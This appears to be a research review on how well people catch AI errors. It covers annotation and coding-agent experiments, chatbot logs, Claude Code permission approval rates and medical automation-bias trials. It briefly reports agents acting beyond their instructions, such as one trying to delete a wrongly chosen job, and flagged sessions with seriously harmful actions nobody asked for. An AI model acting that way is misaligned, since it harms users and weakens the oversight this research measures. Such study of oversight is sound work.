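In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct an AI less when correcting takes work. They asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check ten greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them and modelled the mistakes on ones that language models had made in an earlier project. Half the workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the correct value. The results cover the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

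Workers who had to make the extra effort of entering a value marked fewer figures as wrong, so they caught fewer of the wrong ones but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics.

The same behaviour could look much better if errors were rarer. The catch and false alarm rates below are invented, but they give about the same accuracies as the experiment.

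| | Mark as wrong | Enter the correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures rejected | 70% | 67% |
| Correct figures rejected | 40% | 31% |
| Accuracy when four in seven are wrong | 66% | 68% |
| Accuracy when 2% are wrong | 60% | 69% |

Having to find the right value may stop people from rejecting a figure on a vague suspicion. This benefit matters more when nearly all figures are correct. But if one missed error does as much harm as two hundred needless corrections, the three-point fall in the catch rate would outweigh it.

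How often workers caught an error depended more on the kind of error than on the effort of correcting it. Workers caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of errors that broke one of the rules about which emissions to count, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. In one table the figure was correct, but only 21 per cent of workers accepted it. To see that it was correct, they needed to know about two ways of measuring emissions from electricity.

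The effect of higher stakes is unclear. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate 10 per cent of workers, but accuracy did not improve. In the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned more money. Most of Beck and colleagues' workers had little chance of reaching the top 10 per cent, and extra effort can't replace knowledge of emissions accounting. Anyone can check a maze by tracing the path, so extra effort is more likely to help there.

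Some of the workers had also answered questions about AI a week earlier. Those with favourable views missed more errors, even after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Here a general attitude did help predict behaviour, but the comparison was between people, so it could not show what would happen if someone's attitude changed.

### Early, late and serious errors

Beck and colleagues also started half the workers with three correct figures and the rest with three wrong ones. This had no clear effect on how the workers judged the next seven. Jones and colleagues likewise found that a bad record made little difference unless people saw the correct answers. People who don't notice early errors have no reason to become more careful. Three correct figures may be too few to make anyone complacent.

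Late errors seem to affect trust more. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images that a simulated AI had sorted into harmless and dangerous. Participants played either a military operator or a social media moderator. The AI either made no mistakes or flagged one harmless image as dangerous. That mistake came first, last or at a random point, and was either serious or minor, according to ratings from another group.

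Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a serious mistake came last, compared with an average of 3.35 when a minor mistake came last. When the serious mistake came at the start, the AI had 13 chances to recover. One participant who saw a mistake on the first image said their opinion went from "bad AI tool" to "surprisingly really good AI tool".

The evidence for an interaction between timing and severity is modest. The interaction was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the groups that saw no mistake (*p* = 0.08), and the significant differences between individual groups all came from the military role. The 16 groups had about 23 people each. More importantly for oversight, the study did not measure how often participants caught mistakes, and they rated their trust only at the end, so the ratings may mostly reflect the last thing that went wrong.

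In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded what people did after an error. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python used an AI agent to write six short programs. Two were correct, two failed the automatic tests in a way that pointed to the problem, and two had a silent defect, meaning they passed the tests but broke one of the requirements. The researchers planted all the defects and told participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent.

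Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when one correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, participants fixed about 40 per cent of silent defects, whether the defects came before or after the visible failure.

If a single success undoes the extra care people take after a failure, how careful they are depends heavily on how often the AI fails. Four of the six programs in this experiment were defective, so failures were frequent. A model that is wrong 2 per cent of the time produces an average of 49 correct outputs between errors, so its overseers would nearly always be in the less careful state.

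Participants fixed 28 per cent of silent defects before seeing their results, which they were shown after the third program, and 51 per cent afterwards. This agrees with the benefit of feedback in scripted experiments, but practice or suspicion could also have contributed. One participant said the results had made them think "there might be a trap in the questions".

### Deciding what to check

The same experiment shows at which point people's checks failed. The table follows the 71 silent defects through four steps.

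| Step | Defects remaining | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Silent defects | 71 | |
| Participant checked something the task's requirements made risky | 40 | 56% |
| The check exposed the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Participant recognised it | 30 | 86% |
| Participant fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The biggest loss was at the first step, although in 65 of the 71 cases participants did more than run the required tests. They often reran the example supplied with the task or told the agent to "check" its own work. In a billing task, the agent's program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied example might not have revealed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero.

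Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had failed to fix a defect. For 34 of the 43 unfixed defects, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on programs whose defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on the others. Success also varied by program, from 8 per cent to 75 per cent.

Better tools may not close the gap between people's confidence and their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studies a computer-use agent, which operates websites and programs on a person's behalf. It reports that a new interface helped people find the agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their final accuracy. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also compare oversight strategies in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use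 Agents*.

Most scripted experiments skip the first step in the table. Participants see one short answer and judge whether it is right, so they already know where to look. Someone who supervises an agent has to choose which of many actions or requirements to examine. Suppose people catch 60 per cent of errors when directed to the right sentence, but at work would look there only half the time. Their catch rate at work would be 0.5 × 60 = 30 per cent.

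### How often chatbot users question an answer

Records of ordinary conversations show what people do when nobody asks them to check. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed two collections of conversations with chatbots, one of chats that users had shared publicly and one of chats that users had agreed to contribute to research. They looked for replies to answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation, and found 368,644. A language model then sorted these replies into three groups:

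- checking, such as asking for a source or "Are you sure?";
- challenging, such as saying the answer is wrong or offering a correction;
- accepting, which includes carrying on without comment.

Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7 per cent of the replies. This figure is not a catch rate, because Biswas and Lin did not determine which answers were correct. If *e* is the share of answers that are wrong, *C* the share of wrong answers that users question and *F* the share of correct answers that they question, then

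28.7% = *e* × *C* + (1 − *e*) × *F*.

If 10 per cent of the answers are wrong, users could be questioning every wrong answer and 20.8 per cent of correct ones, or none of the wrong answers and 31.9 per cent of correct ones. The records fit both possibilities and everything in between. A user may also question a wrong answer and still accept it, for example by asking "Are you sure?" and believing a false reassurance.

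The records also leave out anyone who didn't reply. Suppose 100 people receive a wrong answer. Twenty challenge it, 50 continue as if it were right, and 30 leave. The catch rate in the records is 20 out of 70, or 29 per cent. The true rate is 50 per cent if all 30 left because they had spotted the error, and 20 per cent if they all left satisfied.

Checks made outside the chat are easiest to overlook when the user finds nothing wrong. A lawyer might look up a case, find that the chatbot described it correctly and move on to another question. This would count as acceptance in the records, despite the check. If the lawyer had found a mistake and come back with a correction, it would count as a challenge.

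The language model's labels are fairly good. A human reviewer agreed with 89 per cent of a sample of replies labelled as checking and 92 per cent of those labelled as challenging, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed.

Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned more than 70 per cent of the answers. About 14 per cent of conversations that began with a technical request fell into this group, compared with 5 per cent of those that began with a writing request. People who run code find out quickly when it fails, which may explain part of the difference. A scripted experiment that makes everyone judge every answer would hide this variation.

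The records also raise a doubt about experiments that test links to sources. Nearly 32 per cent of the chatbots' answers appealed to an outside authority, such as "research" or "experts", but only 1.3 per cent contained a web address. Some links may have disappeared when the conversations were saved, but many users probably had no links to click and so would seldom have received a benefit that depends on them.

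When an answer expressed uncertainty, the chance of users checking it relative to accepting it was only about 10 per cent higher, with topic, length and other features held constant. Such answers may also have been worse, so the effect of the wording itself could be smaller or larger than this.

### How often people approve an agent's actions

Developers of agents can count approvals directly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users accept 93 per cent of permission requests, and the later announcement says 97 per cent. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself mean that people are careless, but it does limit the possible catch and false alarm rates. If users refuse 3 per cent of requests and a share *e* of requests is dangerous, the catch rate can't exceed 3% ÷ *e*. If one request in ten were dangerous, users could catch at most 30 per cent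 of the dangerous requests. If one in 100 were, the formula would give a limit above 100 per cent, so the approval rate wouldn't restrict the catch rate at all.

Coding agents take many actions without asking the user for permission. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62 per cent of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. The overall catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that produce a request multiplied by the share of those requests that users refuse. If 60 per cent produced a request and users refused 13.6 per cent of those requests, users would stop about 8 per cent of dangerous actions.

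The same users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude Code proposed before starting work. A plan is easier to read than a long series of commands, and changing it early saves more work. Users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39 per cent isn't a catch rate either.

Interviews suggest that developers divide their attention deliberately. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), another interview study, found that the amount of oversight varied with risk, complexity, trust and time pressure. Several interviewees did not read the agent's reasoning closely because it took too long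 or contained too much information. One said that following it closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it.

Paying attention to the plan helps only if the agent follows it. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do, and that they assume code is correct if it passes its tests. The silent defects in the Python experiment were designed so that code could pass its tests and still be wrong. Anthropic gives examples from its own staff's use in which a plan would not have been a reliable guide. In one, a user told the agent to cancel a job, and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

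### What these records say about scripted predictions

The records support the prediction that people let through errors they had a chance to stop. Anthropic used a model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. In 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, the model found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. These were natural errors with real consequences. But the figure covers only flagged sessions and does not measure how many harmful actions users refused.

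False alarm rates from experiments with scripted AI do not carry over to permission requests. People who judged plates of food with Buçinca and colleagues' scripted AI went against about 20 per cent of its correct judgements. Users of Claude Code refuse about 3 per cent of all commands. Even if every refused command were safe and 5 per cent of all commands were dangerous, users would be refusing only 3 ÷ 0.95 = 3.2 per cent of safe commands. Permission requests differ from questions about food in many ways, but a company that used the scripted figure to plan for interruptions from refused safe commands would expect about six times too many.

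Scripted catch rates may also be too high. People in the same experiment caught 48 to 63 per cent of errors, whereas the testers with the coding agent refused 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. This comparison is weaker because the dangerous commands were planted too, and the two studies differ in the task, the participants, and how visible and how common the errors were.

Usage records can't show whether a warning improves sensitivity, or whether links help more than warnings, unless developers vary these features at random and someone grades the outputs. They also don't measure the effect of feedback, because users often never learn whether an answer was right.

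Experts could estimate users' catch rate by grading a random sample of the commands they approved and refused. Suppose users approve 97,000 of 100,000 commands and refuse 3,000, and experts grade 1,000 chosen at random from each group. They find five dangerous commands among the approved ones and 200 among the refused ones. This suggests that users approved 485 dangerous commands in total and refused 600, a catch rate of 600 ÷ 1,085, or 55 per cent. But because the sample of approved commands contained only five dangerous ones, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 79 per cent. To narrow that range, the experts would need to grade many more approved commands, since few of them are dangerous.

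## Automation bias in medicine: planted advice and working tools

Medicine offers the fullest comparison of scripted and working AI. Researchers have studied doctors making similar decisions with advice from an invented system, with altered advice from a language model, and with tools that hospitals already use. A biopsy or years of follow-up can also show whether the AI was right, whereas nobody knows how many dangerous commands coding-agent users approve.

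### Invented and biased advice

Two influential experiments from 2023 used systems quite unlike today's language models. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the system some credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

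| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with right advice | Rated correctly with wrong advice | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 |

The accuracy figures for wrong advice are a lower limit on how often radiologists caught the error, because BI-RADS has several categories. A radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion but chose a different wrong rating still counts as incorrect, despite having caught the error.

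The radiologists never rated the mammograms without advice, so the differences combine the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice, and the experiment cannot separate the two. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 70 per cent correctly on their own, right advice added about 10 points and wrong advice took away about 50. If they would have rated 78 per cent correctly, the figures are about 2 and 58.

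In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that no patient's care depended on these ratings and that systems in clinical use are wrong far less often. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice.

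*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) did include a baseline without AI. Clinicians read nine written cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were each the cause. Two cases came without AI and six came with an AI's predictions (HealthDay, 2023). Compared with the baseline, clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, and 11.3 points less accurate when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. Explanations did not reduce the harm from the biased model.

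A baseline without AI can also change what a study seems to show about experts. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers judge 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI marked an aneurysm on some scans that had none. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of these scans as unremarkable without AI and 23 per cent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable both times. Without the readings done without AI, a comparison of right and wrong advice could not have shown that the experts' rate stayed the same. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so a moderate effect on the experts is still possible.

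### Errors inserted into a language model's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) applied the planted-error design to language models. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half the physicians got the model's recommendations unchanged, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70 per cent in both groups chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

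Graders scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians with unchanged advice averaged 84.9 per cent and those with altered advice 73.3 per cent; the adjusted difference was 14 points (95 per cent interval 8 to 20). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1 per cent with altered advice; the adjusted difference was 18 points.

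The 14-point gap appears to be an average over all six cases, three of which came with good advice in both groups, so it probably understates the harm done by one wrong answer. If those three cases made no difference, the other three account for the whole gap, and the loss per altered case was about 14 ÷ 0.5 = 28 points. If the altered advice affected only people who consulted it, and 70 per cent did so in each case, the loss among them was about 28 ÷ 0.7 = 40 points. Scores also varied more in the group with altered advice (a standard deviation of 30.5, against 19.7), as they would if its members did well on some cases and badly on others.

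All these figures compare wrong advice with right advice. Because nobody worked without AI, the trial can't show whether the physicians with altered advice did worse than they would have done alone. It does show that trained physicians can still be misled, but it can't show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained group.

A breast-imaging experiment from October 2026, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, scored automation bias differently. It showed trainee radiologists an incorrect "AI interpretation" with a numerical risk estimate, and counted automation bias whenever a trainee gave the same wrong answer. As with Shaw and Nave's puzzles, this score overstates the AI's influence, because some trainees would have made the same mistake alone.

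### Physicians with a live model

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, let physicians question a live model that made its own errors. They randomly assigned 50 physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine to work through difficult written cases with either their usual digital resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4. Sánchez reports median scores of 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95 per cent interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

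The group seems to have relied on the model too little, which is the opposite of automation bias. A physician who had copied the answers behind the 92 per cent would have done much better. But the physicians may never have seen those answers, because in a live conversation the model's output depends on the question. Goh and colleagues suggest that ineffective prompts were one reason for the result. They also suggest that physicians stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The trial tested none of these explanations. A script would have hidden any effect of poor prompts, because it gives everyone the same answer regardless of what they ask.

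Sánchez, who excluded preprints, calls this the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning. Later work by other researchers includes *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a randomised trial of whether training helps 60 licensed physicians reason better when they have a model. GPT-4 is well behind current models. A stronger model would make fewer errors and might cope better with a vague question, but physicians could still ignore its good advice.

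Some radiology studies use a model's natural errors but no live conversation. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes one where radiologists read unedited advice from GPT-4, including wrong diagnoses and invented details. One group saw a single diagnosis, a second saw five ranked possibilities, and a third saw step-by-step reasoning. The third group made the most accurate diagnoses overall. Step-by-step reasoning might have made right advice more convincing, wrong advice easier to reject, or both. Determining which would require separate results for right and wrong advice.

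Researchers can also vary how often the AI is wrong without planting errors. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a study with two versions of AI help. In one, GPT-5 received written descriptions of the images and was right in 76 per cent of cases. In the other, GPT-4o received the images themselves and was right in 27 per cent. The model and its input changed along with the error rate, so a difference in how often readers caught errors could not be attributed to the error rate alone.

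### Working tools in screening

MASAI, the largest trial of a working tool, took place in Sweden's breast-screening programme. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. According to Sánchez, screening found cancer in 6.4 of every 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

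Interval cancers, which surface between screening rounds, occurred at a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The rate should have been higher with AI if radiologists had missed many extra cancers by trusting it when it flagged nothing. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so an increase of more than about a fifth is unlikely. The radiologists may still have overlooked some cancers because of the AI, as long as it helped them find at least as many others.

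AI support also cut the reading workload by 44 per cent, so MASAI compared two ways of organising screening rather than the same radiologists with and without advice. Colonoscopy trials come closer to that comparison, because the software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. In one trial of 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 40.4 per cent of those examined without the software and 54.8 per cent of those examined with it. In another trial of 1,058 patients, the figures were 20.3 and 29.1 per cent.

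*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested how readers perform when a working tool is wrong. Ten experienced readers from England's breast-screening service judged 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool made by Lunit. The tool made its own errors, but the researchers chose cases so that it missed 14 cancers and wrongly marked 14 healthy women. On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. On the 14 healthy women, their median specificity rose from 21 to 39 per cent, even though the tool had marked something suspicious. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that in one of these cases, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when they worked alone and only two did so with AI.

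Both changes would occur if readers had become less willing to recall women for more tests in the second round. All the readers worked without AI first, so the order of the rounds could have contributed. The share of healthy women they would have recalled fell from 79 to 61 per cent, a drop of 0.53 on the *z* scale. The same drop would lower sensitivity from 71 to roughly 51 per cent. General reluctance to recall could therefore explain about 20 of the 32 points of lost sensitivity, leaving 12 for the effect of the missing marks. Having half the readers start with AI would have separated the effect of the order from that of the missing marks.

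Eye-tracking gave some evidence that readers searched the missed cancers less thoroughly, though the change was small, from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second. An earlier study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), reports that AI made radiologists more accurate and that they spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This saves time when the AI marks the right place, but when it misses a cancer, radiologists may spend less time on the area that contains it.

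Second readers may also correct an AI's errors less often than a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, either an AI or a radiologist read each mammogram first, and a second reader made the final decision.

| First reader | Cancers found by first reader | Cancers found after second reading | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 84.3% | 90.7% | 6.4 |
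| AI | 83.6% | 85.2% | 1.6 |

A second reader can also dismiss a cancer that the first reader found, so the gains are not catch rates. The AI's misses could also have been harder for people to see, though in Taib and colleagues' study, readers working alone found most of the cancers that the tool missed.

The same study shows how much behaviour in a test set can differ from behaviour at work. For a population in which 0.6 per cent of women have cancer, its results imply recall of about 208 women per 1,000 with an AI as first reader and 168 with a radiologist. In MASAI's interim results, the figures were 22 with AI support and 20 with standard reading. Even without AI, the test-set figure is about eight times the figure in MASAI. Part of the gap may come from unusually difficult images or different recall policies, but readers also have good reason to recall more women when they expect many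 cancers. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) studied this directly, using mammograms from ordinary screening in a set where half the women had cancer.

### Harm given an error and net benefit

The table brings together the main results. A positive effect means that doctors did better with AI, or with better advice.

| Study | Who made the errors | Share of outputs wrong | Outcome | Effect (percentage points) |
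|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, invented AI | Researchers | 30% (12 of 40) | Correct ratings, wrong advice against right advice | −37 to −60 |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | Researchers, through the bias | Set by the researchers | Diagnostic accuracy against no AI | −11.3 |
| Qazi and colleagues, altered GPT-4o advice | Researchers | 50% (3 of 6) | Reasoning score against unaltered advice | −14 |
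| Taib and colleagues, working tool | The tool, in selected cases | 47% (28 of 60) | Sensitivity on missed cancers against no AI | −32 |
| Goh and colleagues, live GPT-4 | The model | As it occurred | Reasoning score against usual resources | +2 |
| MASAI, working tool | The tool | As it occurred | Sensitivity against two radiologists | +6.7 |
| Larger-effect colonoscopy trial, working tool | The tool | As it occurred | Patients with an adenoma found, against no AI | +14.4 |

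Planted-error studies measure how much worse people do when the advice is wrong, while trials of working tools measure the average effect over all cases, most of which may come with good advice. Their opposite results therefore don't show that scripted AI harms doctors and working AI helps them. The two kinds of study also report effects on different scales. In MASAI, the same improvement is 6.7 points when measured as the share of cancers found, but 0.14 points as the share of women in whom screening found cancer.

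Harm and benefit are connected by a simple formula. If an AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, right advice adds *G* points to accuracy, and wrong advice takes away *L*, all compared with working alone, then

net benefit = (1 − *e*) × *G* − *e* × *L*.

Suppose advice is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and lowers performance by 14 points in those cases, but raises it by 5 points in the rest. The net benefit is 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 14 = 4.05 points. A planted-error study could find the 14-point loss and a trial of the working tool could find the 4-point gain, and both would be correct. If the loss were 28 points instead of 14, the net benefit would still be about 3.4 points.

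The same tool would look harmful in an experiment where half the advice was wrong, since 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 14 = −4.5. Benefit and harm cancel out when *e* = *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*), which is about 26 per cent in this example. With Jabbour and colleagues' figures, harm would exceed benefit once clinicians got more than about 28 per cent of their predictions from the biased model and the rest from the standard one (4.4 ÷ (4.4 + 11.3) = 0.28). Dratsch and colleagues' experiment can't provide a threshold because it had no baseline. The threshold for inexperienced radiologists would be about 16 per cent if they rated 70 per cent correctly alone, but only 3 per cent if they rated 78 per cent correctly.

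Neither the net benefit of advice nor the loss from its errors determines the other. If 5 per cent of advice is wrong, a net benefit of about 4 points could mean that right advice adds 4.3 points and wrong advice does no harm. It could also mean that right advice adds 6.9 points and wrong advice takes away 50. The difference matters to a hospital because in the second case it could gain a lot by helping its doctors catch errors. Similarly, the near-zero effect that Goh and colleagues found doesn't show that physicians handled GPT-4's errors well.

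An average over cases also weights all points equally. In the first example, right advice adds 4.75 points and wrong advice subtracts 0.7. The tool would do more harm than good if a lost point mattered more than about seven times as much as a gained one. This could happen if the AI helped with many minor diagnoses but sometimes led doctors to miss a fatal one.

Both effects can appear in one study. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in pathology in which a deep-learning assistant improved overall performance but led readers to follow its wrong suggestions on hard cases. The formula also shows how Taib and colleagues' result could be consistent with MASAI's. If a tool fails to mark 15 of every 100 cancers, and this lowers readers' sensitivity on those 15 by 32 points, readers miss about five more cancers. They still find more cancers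 overall if the tool's marks raise their sensitivity on the other 85 by more than 5.6 points.

### How reviews combine these designs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), summarises research on advanced AI for governments. It concludes that there is evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, "including medical diagnostics", and cites four publications: Dratsch and colleagues' experiment with an invented AI, Qazi and colleagues' trial with altered advice, an experiment with AI decision support, and an article on the burden of reviewing text from language models. The same passage also cites Beck and colleagues' annotation experiment, in which researchers prepared the supposed AI's figures.

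This evidence is enough to support the claim that the bias exists, because planted errors can show that doctors sometimes follow wrong advice. The passage gives no figure for how often they do so in practice, but it also omits the fact that researchers wrote or inserted the errors in the two diagnostic studies. It says that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, but doesn't include how common the errors are or who made them. It also leaves out MASAI and the trial by Goh and colleagues, so a reader could easily mistake evidence of harm when the advice is wrong for evidence that AI makes doctors worse overall.

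Bengio and colleagues warn that tests of AI models often fail to predict how the models behave in real use. The same warning applies to experiments on the people who oversee those models. Bengio and colleagues also list researchers' limited access to records of real interactions among the gaps in the evidence.

The report also gives a percentage-point change as a percentage when it says that doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI "had dropped by 6%" three months after AI support was introduced. According to Sánchez, the underlying study of colonoscopies in Poland found that doctors detected an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of unassisted procedures before the AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The fall was 6 percentage points, or about 21 per cent of the original rate. Because the study compared two periods, other changes over those months could explain some of the fall.

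Some reviews describe the mammogram experiment more accurately than others. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, says that the AI was "purported" and the setting experimental. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* instead describes a computer-aided detection system that deliberately gave wrong suggestions, and says the images were identical under right and wrong advice. But each radiologist saw the right and wrong suggestions on different mammograms, so differences in difficulty could have widened or narrowed the gap in performance between the two. The same review says that no comparable experiment has tested sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans, and that its conclusions about them are extrapolations.

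Sánchez's review treats the study designs separately, classing the benefits in MASAI and the colonoscopy trials as demonstrated and most of the evidence of automation bias as an early signal. Sánchez chose not to combine the harms into one estimate, and notes that researchers usually make trials large enough to detect a benefit but seldom large enough to detect harm. Better trials of harm would still answer a different question from MASAI's unless they counted the tool's errors as they arose in ordinary use.

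Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physicians with AI did no better than the AI alone. As with the larger meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, this could be because doctors accept wrong advice, reject right advice, or both, and the pooled net result doesn't show which. The two errors need different remedies, since warnings might make doctors less likely to accept wrong advice but more likely to reject right advice.

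### Measuring a natural catch rate

Catch rates for naturally occurring errors are available for simpler software. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of programs that interpret electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. When the software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians caught the error in about three-quarters of cases. In 10 per cent of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs. The catch rate is far higher than the 20 to 46 per cent of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly after wrong advice. But a doctor can check a heart rhythm directly on the recording, and the figure excludes cases in which the software missed the condition.

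To measure such a rate for a language model or a screening tool, a trial would have to record the AI's output in each case, including when it flagged nothing, and what the doctor then decided. For a language model, the trial would have to record the whole conversation, because a follow-up question may change the advice. The researchers would also need a diagnosis made independently of the AI and the doctor.

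That diagnosis is hard to get when neither the AI nor the doctor detects cancer, since doctors rarely order a biopsy in that case. Suppose a tool misses 40 cancers and doctors find 20 of them anyway. If only eight of the other 20 are diagnosed during follow-up, the doctors' catch rate will appear to be 20 ÷ 28, or 71 per cent, when it is really 50 per cent. Longer follow-up reduces the problem but adds cancers that were not yet visible at screening.

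A catch rate alone also doesn't show how much harm the AI's error did, because doctors might have missed the same cancers without the AI. Researchers can measure the harm by hiding the AI's output from a random group of doctors. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021) did this with 22 physicians, who read 16 written cases. Half of the physicians also saw a working AI's list of ten possible diagnoses for each case. The list contained the correct diagnosis in eight cases and lacked it in the other eight. Comparing the two groups of physicians on each set of eight cases gives *G* and *L* for natural errors. The researchers could then combine these with the tool's actual error rate, although physicians who met errors less often might check less carefully.

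Another option, the usual one in studies of reliance, is to record each person's decision before and after the AI's advice. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*. However, having to commit to a decision first may make doctors less inclined to follow the AI than they would be at work.

Even the largest trials contain few cases of the most serious error, a cancer that the tool misses. In MASAI, about half the women had AI-supported screening, and about eight in every 1,000 of them had a cancer found at screening or before the next one, roughly 420 cancers in all. If the tool missed 10 per cent of these, the trial would contain 42 such errors, enough to estimate a catch rate by radiologists near 50 per cent to within about 15 percentage points. Narrowing this to 10 points would take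 about 120,000 women with AI-supported screening.

Hospitals could get more cases by planting errors in ordinary work. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which organisations test whether employees depend too much on AI. A drill can keep errors rare and leave the doctor's usual workload unchanged, but someone must step in before a wrong decision reaches the patient.

Any of these trials would have to record when doctors consult the AI. In *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research* (Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues, 2025), ten dental specialists used a working prototype to diagnose mouth lesions from images. They said that in practice they would use it mainly for complex or ambiguous cases, and would also consider factors such as the patient's age, smoking and braces. Suppose a fifth of cases are hard, and a tool is wrong in 20 per cent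 of those and 2 per cent of the rest. It would be wrong in 5.6 per cent of all cases, but a doctor who consulted it only on hard ones would get wrong advice 20 per cent of the time.
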